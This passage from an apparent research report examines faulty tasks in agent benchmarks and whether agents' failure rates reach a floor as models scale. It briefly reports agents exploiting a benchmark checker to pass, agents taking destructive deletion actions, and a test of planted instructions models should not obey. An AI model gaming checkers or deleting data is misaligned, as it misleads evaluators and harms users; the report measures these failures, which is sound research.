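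That is enough to change conclusions about which failures persist. Between the smaller and larger Qwen3-Coder models, wrong patches fell by 19% (from 154 to 125) and search failures by 37%. If all 82 faulty tasks had ended as wrong patches for both models, only 72 and 43 of the wrong patches would be real, a drop of 40%, which is close to the drop in search failures. This extreme case is unlikely, since GPT-5.2 passed some nearly impossible tasks, but a smaller correction would also make the drop in wrong patches larger.

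Faults are even more common in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues relied on an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025), which found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 in their own audit, which they completed before learning of Cuadron and colleagues' audit. The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks (a kappa of about 0.64), which is good agreement for such a judgment.

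When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had found to be faulty, the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the chance that all five runs succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents' average pass^5 on the removed tasks was about 1.6%. On the sound tasks, agents still failed at least one of five runs 60% of the time on average, so cleaning the benchmark left most of the unreliability in place. Rabanser and colleagues found that cleaning raised accuracy and made agents' stated confidence more accurate, but did not reliably make their results more consistent, probably because an agent that always fails a task already counts as consistent.

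After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

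A model can still pass some of the broken tasks in this audit. The best model scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks and must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement or remembering the original code.

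Harbor-Index began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Shi and colleagues kept the 1,311 that three frontier models had solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash audited each task, rejecting those whose tests checked unstated requirements or whose difficulty came from trivial details such as spacing. That left 307 for people to review. The reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. 82 tasks remained after repairs and a final selection. Since the automated audit had already removed many faulty tasks, probably more than a third of the 1,311 were broken.

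### The trouble with auditing only failures

Most of these audits looked mainly at tasks that agents failed, which saves work but makes the results easy to misread:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | How the auditors chose them | Faulty, share of audited tasks | Faulty, share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 59% | At least 16% |
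| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | An automated filter flagged them | 70% or 87% | At least 27% or 34% |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | All tasks, with failed runs as evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Harbor-Index candidates | 307 | Frontier models failed them and an AI auditor passed them | About a third | Unknown |

The share of failed tasks that an audit finds to be broken depends on how good the agents were. In the worked example, broken tasks make up 25% of the small model's failures and 89% of the large model's on the same benchmark. The 59% figure therefore doesn't generalize to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, or to the failures of a model weaker or stronger than o3.

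An audit of failures also misses every task that an agent got wrong but still passed. Suppose the medium model in the example also got 10 sound tasks wrong but passed them because the tests were weak. Its real failure rate would be 25 of 475 tasks, or 5.3%, but an audit of its failures would still give 3.2%. Auditors' mistakes can push the estimate either way. If they wrongly blame 3 of the 15 real failures on broken tasks, the rate drops to 2.5%. If they overlook 3 of the 25 broken tasks, it rises to 18 of 478, or 3.8%.

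A random sample can turn up different faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It found many tests that were too lenient. In one task, the agent had to let people register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. An audit that started from failures would probably have missed this fault. (The auditor relied partly on Claude, which may also explain some of the difference from OpenAI's findings.)

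Some checks can be run on every task, however agents did on it. The reference solution should pass the tests, and an agent that does nothing should fail them. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solutions failed on 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and that another 11 tasks gave no verdict or wouldn't build. These results come from the researchers' own setup, so some of the tasks may work elsewhere. On the tasks that did work, an agent that did nothing always failed. But passing both checks doesn't prove a task is fair, since the pylint task's reference solution would naturally use the function name that its tests require.

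Language models make audits cheaper, but people still need to check the results because the models also flag sound tasks. On τ-bench, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, along with 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the same 25, along with 9 that they considered sound.

### Failures that survive the cleaning

Faulty tasks don't explain all the remaining failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned questions from 15 popular benchmarks and found that the frontier models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems. Errors in the original answer keys had hidden these failures, because they were hard to distinguish from a model's last few mistakes. The benchmarks mostly tested single answers rather than agents' work, and the models are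 now old.

When agents fail a task, the most direct evidence that it is possible comes from people doing it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test with emotional users, corrected 101 of its 580 tasks before release. A person using the same kind of tools then completed selected tasks that every tested model had failed in every attempt. Those tasks are possible, but the others that every model failed may not be.

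GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored highest on the finished Harbor-Index, at 28.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.4% and the weakest model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, 2.4%. The scores are low by design, since the set contains only tasks that frontier models had mostly failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used to select the tasks, which may have lowered its score further.

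Few of these failures seem to come from bad grading. The Terminal-Bench team had a judge model re-examine 1,414 runs. It found that 9 of the 143 passing runs had exploited the checker and that 39 of the 1,271 failures came from faults in the grading or the infrastructure. Counting all 39 as successes would lower the failure rate only from 90% to 87%. Another 444 runs timed out without an answer, and some of those might have succeeded with more time. In the remaining 788 failures, 56% of all runs, the agent produced an answer that the judge considered wrong, including 361 that were almost right.

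Genuine failures can still decline with scale. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer set of 74 hard tasks, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 scored 14.3% (Luna), 20.8% (Terra) and 34.4% (Sol). Newer releases have also improved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% on this test, about the same as on Harbor-Index. Opus 5 scored 42.7% in a separate set of results published by Snorkel AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have almost the same scores in both sets of results, so a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the gain.

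## Telling an asymptote from a plateau

Even on sound tasks, a failure rate that has stopped falling may have reached a floor or may only have paused. Researchers usually try to tell which by fitting a curve to the failure rates of several model sizes and extrapolating it. But very different curves can fit the same few points, so the estimated floor may depend more on the choice of curve than on the agents.

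### Four candidate curves

In these formulas, $e$ is the failure rate and $x$ is model size relative to the smallest model tested.

| Curve | Formula | Quantities to fit | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law to zero | $e = a\,x^{-b}$ | 2 | 0 |
| Power law with a floor | $e = c + a\,x^{-b}$ | 3 | $c$ |
| S-shaped | $e = 1 - \exp(-a\,x^{-b})$ | 2 | 0 |
| Power law with one break | $e = c + a\,x^{-b}\left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-hf}$ | 6 | $c$, if $b + h > 0$ |

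If the failure rate follows a power law to zero, each doubling in model size removes the same fraction of the failures, which is 19% if $b$ is 0.3. Each doubling removes that fraction of only the part above $c$ if the rate has a floor at $c$.

Both of these curves start falling immediately. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many real curves begin flat, as an S-shaped curve can. Krajewski and colleagues used this shape to describe language models' accuracy on 12 benchmarks, using training compute instead of model size. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0.5, the failure rate is 95% at the starting size, then 61%, 26%, 9% and 3% after successive tenfold increases. Once the rate is low, the curve is almost the same as a power law that approaches zero.

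Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed the last curve, whose slope changes around size $d$, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. The exponent is $b$ before the break and $b + h$ after it, and $f$ sets how gradual the change is. This curve can describe a plateau that ends. With $c = 0$, $b = 0$, $a = 0.25$, $d = 100$, $h = 1$ and $f = 0.25$, the failure rate is 25% at relative sizes 1 and 10, 21% at 100 and 2.5% at 1,000. Someone who stopped testing at size 10 would see a constant failure rate and could mistake the plateau for a permanent floor.

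### Trends that reversed

None of the first three curves can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, but real trends have done both. The best-documented cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the more than eighty entries won prizes. The organisers tested models with up to 280 billion parameters.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested Google's PaLM models on the same eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. On six it got worse and then improved, and on one it improved throughout.

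One of the tasks had questions such as what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models guessed, while larger ones connected beagles with dogs but missed the "not", so they chose the wrong answer more often than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models commonly learn an easier task that resembles the real one, and that still larger models learn to ignore that easier task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

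Another task is closer to the loops that agents get stuck in. The model was instructed to end a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly. The larger models nearly always continued the pattern. Some of the smallest did slightly better, possibly because they were worse at noticing it. With PaLM, this was one of the four tasks on which performance kept getting worse as the model grew. But with a single worked example in the prompt, performance improved again at the largest size, and when the example included written reasoning, performance rose with size.

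A problem can remain after the trend reverses. On many of the six tasks that recovered, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's own report, also describes a reversal in the other direction. On a test with planted instructions that the model should not obey, performance improved with size and then got worse. The report concludes that nobody knows how to predict the size at which a trend will reverse, or even the direction of the change.

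These were mostly short multiple-choice questions given to models that are now old. But trends in agents' failures can reverse too, as the trend in the Qwen3.5 agents' loops did in VirtualHome. Anyone who had tested only the two smaller models would have concluded that loops get worse as models grow.

### Two curves that agree at both ends

Suppose, then, that the trend doesn't reverse and that the only question is whether it has a floor. Take these two invented curves:

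$$e = 0.40\,x^{-0.3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e = 0.05 + 0.35\,x^{-0.374}.$$

| Relative size | No floor | Floor of 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | none |
| 4 | 26.4% | 25.8% | 0.55 points |
| 16 | 17.4% | 17.4% | none |
| 256 | 7.6% | 9.4% | 1.8 points |

With 500 runs, a measured rate of about 26% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{500}} \approx 0.02,$$

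or 2 percentage points. The difference at size 4 is about a quarter of that, so 500 runs of each model can't distinguish the curves.

A difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This would take about 50,000 runs at size 4 if the rates at the other two sizes were known exactly. Those rates would also have chance errors, which raise the requirement to nearly 80,000 runs at each of the three sizes.

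A much larger model helps more than extra runs do. At size 256, about 1,800 runs would be enough to distinguish 7.6% from 9.4% if both predictions were exact. But a power law fitted to 500 runs at each of the three smaller sizes could predict anything from about 5.2% to 11.0% at size 256, which includes both values, so the smaller models need more runs too. Roughly 4,000 runs at each of the four sizes would be enough, or eight runs of every task in a 500-task benchmark. With 500 runs per size, the test would detect the floor less than a fifth of the time.

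### Why three sizes can't test a floor

A power law with a floor has three adjustable quantities, so it can pass exactly through three points whenever the rate, on a logarithmic scale, falls by less at the second step than at the first. A perfect fit to three model sizes is then guaranteed, so it is no evidence for the curve. Data from a fourth size are needed to show that the curve is wrong.

If each model is larger than the last by the same factor, the floor follows directly from the three failure rates:

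$$c = \frac{e_1 e_3 - e_2^2}{e_1 + e_3 - 2e_2}.$$

This formula is very sensitive to chance. Suppose the true curve has no floor and the real rates are 40.0%, 26.4% and 17.4%. If chance lowers the middle measurement by one standard error, to 24.4%, the formula gives a floor of about 12%. If chance raises it by the same amount, the formula gives a large negative number, which is impossible for a failure rate.

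A researcher could report a range for the floor instead of a single value, but the range would exclude almost nothing. With 500 runs at each of these three sizes, the data are consistent at the 95% level with any floor from zero to about 17%, which is the largest model's failure rate.

The Nemotron-3 results have the same problem. Among runs that found the right lines, the patch failed in 47% for the smallest model, 36% for the middle one and 25% for the largest. If we fit curves through the smallest and largest models, a power law that falls to zero gives 35% for the middle model, and a curve with a floor of 20% gives 32%. The measured 36% fits the curve with no floor slightly better, but its standard error is about 2.6 points, so it can't rule out the other. The same-family comparisons of agents in this report cover only two to four sizes each, so curve fitting alone can't establish a floor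 in any of them.

### How much fitted floors vary

The problem remains in studies with far more data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained many small language models and fitted their text-prediction loss with curves that have a floor. They compared independent estimates of the curve, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the curve begins to level off.

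The choice of floor can change a practical conclusion. The same team compared two language model designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They fitted curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked the curves on models with 134 million. The curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Both sets of curves predicted the larger models about equally well, so the check did not show which set was right.

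Part of the reason is that the floor isn't measured separately. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that the floor's uncertainty is tied to that of the other two quantities. A higher floor with a steeper fall can match the same points as a lower floor with a gentler fall, as the two invented curves show.

Results from small models can also mislead if the models are badly set up. Lourie and colleagues found no visible trend in loss when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and found an accurate trend only when they tried 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to these settings. For agents, the equivalent danger is probably a harness or prompt that works worse for small models than for large ones. That would raise the small models' failure rates and make the whole curve look steeper than it is.

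### Floors fitted to curves that have none

So far the trouble has been chance error. A fitted floor can also be wrong because the true curve has a different shape, and more runs don't fix that. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, examined curves of the form

$$e = \exp\left\{-\left[\alpha \ln(x/x_0)\right]^{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\alpha$ and $x_0$ set the scale and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1, this is an ordinary power law. If $\beta$ is smaller, the error falls more slowly than any power law, but it still approaches zero. None of these curves has a floor.

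Ignatov simulated data from them with a little noise and fitted a power law with a floor. The 11 simulated points covered a 164-fold range of the resource (size or compute). Both figures were typical of the 117 published curves in the study.

| $\beta$ | Fitted floor, as a share of the lowest error measured | True floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 45% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0 |

In the 117 published curves, the typical fitted floor was 96% of the lowest error. A curve without a floor gives the same result when $\beta$ is about 0.10.

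The mathematics behind this is short enough to check. Write $y$ for $\ln x$. On a power law with a floor, the slope is $e' = -b(e - c)$ and the rate at which the slope changes is $e'' = b^2(e - c)$, so

$$c = e - \frac{(e')^2}{e''}.$$

Fitting a floor therefore amounts to measuring how quickly the fall is slowing down. Putting Ignatov's curve into this formula gives an apparent floor, as a share of the current failure rate, of

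$$\frac{c}{e} = \frac{1-\beta}{(1-\beta) + \beta S}, \qquad S = -\ln e.$$

This agrees with the proposition in the paper. The share is zero only when $\beta$ is 1. For $\beta = 0.6$, the apparent floor moves as the models improve:

| Current failure rate | Apparent floor, share of that rate | Apparent floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.13% |

A researcher who studied models that fail half the time would report a floor of about a quarter of all runs. Better models would later fail in fewer than a quarter of runs, and a new fit would give a lower floor.

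Ignatov concludes that no fitted floor of this kind is evidence of a real one. That is right if the failure rate might be falling more slowly than a power law, which nobody has ruled out for agents. A precise fit would still be some evidence of a real floor if there were independent reasons to expect a power law. The 117 curves also come mostly from other kinds of machine learning, such as image recognition, so the study's typical values are weak evidence about agents.

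The same paper shows that if the failure rate is a sum of power laws, as with the mixture of fast and slow failure modes in the theory section, the three-point formula always gives a floor at least as high as the true one. Apart from chance error, the fitted floor is then an upper bound on the true floor. This doesn't hold for a failure that stays level until a larger model acquires a missing skill. In that case, we can safely say only that the floor lies between zero and the lowest rate measured so far, and even that assumes the rate won't rise again.

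The fitted floor can also depend on the choice of horizontal axis. For one set of images, Ignatov fitted floors against model size and two measures of speed and got 8.5%, 11.2% and 12.4%. No single value lay within the margins of error of all three. A floor caused by bad labels in the test should have been about the same each time.

Some floors can't be distinguished from slow declines. For example, a failure rate that stays at exactly 5% is hard to tell from one that follows $0.05\,x^{-0.001}$. The second approaches zero, but a model a billion times larger would still fail 4.9% of the time. No feasible experiment could separate the two, and users wouldn't benefit from knowing which was correct. For planning, it is more useful to know how far the rate is likely to fall over the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in size.

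### Predicting a larger model before testing it

A fairer test of a curve is to fit it to all but the largest model and see how well it predicts that one. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, did this for models that match images with text. They fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with less than a chosen amount of compute, then measured its error on models trained with more. For one large model outside their fitted range, the curve predicted an accuracy of 79.6%, with a 95% range of 78.8% to 80.4%. Another team had measured 79.2%.

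Nezhurina and colleagues had dense measurements, covering 15 model designs and 11 amounts of training data. They found that one type of model was better at low compute and the other at high compute, which is a reason not to rely on a comparison at a single size.

Success on the held-out model supports the curve only over the range tested, not all the way to its asymptote, and doesn't show which curve is best in general. Krajewski and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with a broken power law on models that had up to 6.7 times more training compute than any used in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the S-shaped curve and 2.5 for the broken power law, but each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. Different curves will probably predict different failure modes best.

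Caballero and colleagues got better results with broken curves. Of the five formulas they compared, theirs made the most accurate predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. But with one break, their formula has six quantities to fit, so testing it requires results from at least seven model sizes. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they had results from eight sizes, so they fitted the formula to seven and predicted the largest. That worked well for some tasks, but for many others the results varied so much by chance that seven sizes were far too few.

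Even perfect measurements can't reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed data almost up to the break. By analogy, someone studying a failure that has plateaued may have no warning that the plateau will end at the next model size.

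### How small a fall could the test have detected?

Whether a failure rate counts as level depends on how small a fall the researchers could have detected. With 500 runs of each of two models and failure rates of about 25%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of nearly 8 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Running both models on the same tasks can make somewhat smaller falls detectable. A report that the rate "did not change" should therefore state the smallest change the test could reliably detect.

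Some researchers define a plateau by usefulness instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, studied thinking at run time, where a model makes several attempts or reconsiders its answer several times. In their formula, success after $N$ rounds is

$$F(N) = F_{\max}\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in each round and $F_{\max}$ is the highest success rate possible. The plateau begins when one more round would add less than a chosen amount. Suppose that $F_{\max}$ is 80% and $p$ is 30%. If a gain of less than 1 point counts as negligible, the plateau begins at 9 rounds. If the threshold is 0.1 points, it begins at 16. This is sensible for deciding when to stop paying for more thinking, but it can't show that success has reached its limit. The researchers acknowledge that $F_{\max}$ is hard to determine.

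For rare failures, the measured rate is often zero. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

$$r = \frac{3}{n},$$

which is known as the *rule of three*. If an agent deletes nothing important in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on its deletion rate is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 runs without a deletion. A single deletion in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

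The bound on a conditional rate can be much higher. Suppose an agent had the opportunity to delete something in only 60 of 600 runs and never did so. The bound is 0.5% over all runs but 5% over the runs with an opportunity. A more capable agent that has the opportunity in most runs could therefore delete things in far more than 0.5% of them. Running ten tasks 60 times each is also less informative than running 600 different tasks, because the dangerous situation may not arise in any of the ten.

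Seeing zero failures doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved, either. If a smaller model makes three destructive errors in 300 runs and a larger one makes none in 300, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time.

### A procedure for agents

No published study of agents has combined all of these checks for a single failure mode. A study that did could proceed as follows.

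1. Define the failure and fix the harness before running anything. Every model should have the same tools, step limit and memory, and the same rule or judge should label its runs. People should check a sample of labels for each model, since a judge's false alarms can look like a floor.

2. Choose models from one family, with sizes as far apart as possible. Four sizes are the minimum for testing a power law with a floor, and a fifth, larger one should be kept for the prediction test. If the family has only three sizes, researchers can still report whether the failure rate fell, but they should not fit a floor.

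3. Remove broken tasks for all the models at once. People should check a random sample of the tasks that agents passed as well as those they failed. If the researchers drop only tasks that the largest model failed, they will make its failure rate look too low.

4. Calculate the conditional rate for each failure mode and fit the curves to each mode separately. Where possible, use only tasks on which every model got far enough for the failure to occur, and report the rate over all runs as well.

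5. Write down each curve's prediction for the largest model, with its margin of error, and only then run that model. If two curves both predict the result, the study hasn't distinguished them. Researchers who test ten failure modes at the 5% level should also expect some false alarms: if none of the modes has a floor, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to.

6. Report the whole range of floors that the data allow. To find it, try each possible floor in turn, refit the other quantities and keep every floor for which the curve still fits acceptably. If the range includes zero, the data don't establish a floor. If it runs from zero to the largest model's failure rate, they say almost nothing about one.

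7. Run the largest model again on the tasks it failed. Twenty new failures in twenty runs put the chance of success below about 14%, whereas a few successes show that the failure is only occasional. If every run fails, someone should confirm that a person can complete the task with the same tools.

8. Change one thing at a time on those tasks: more thinking, different training or a different harness. If the failure rate drops, something other than size was keeping it high. The model may have had a real floor under the old conditions, but users don't have to accept it. If nothing lowers the rate, a floor becomes more likely, although the next larger model could still bring it down.

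The last two steps need no curve fitting and no larger model, so it is often best to start with them. Thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 when greater size had not, and a confirmation policy brought destructive actions to 0.0% in all three sizes of GPT-5.6. In both cases, someone fitting a curve to model size alone could have inferred a floor that a change of settings removed.
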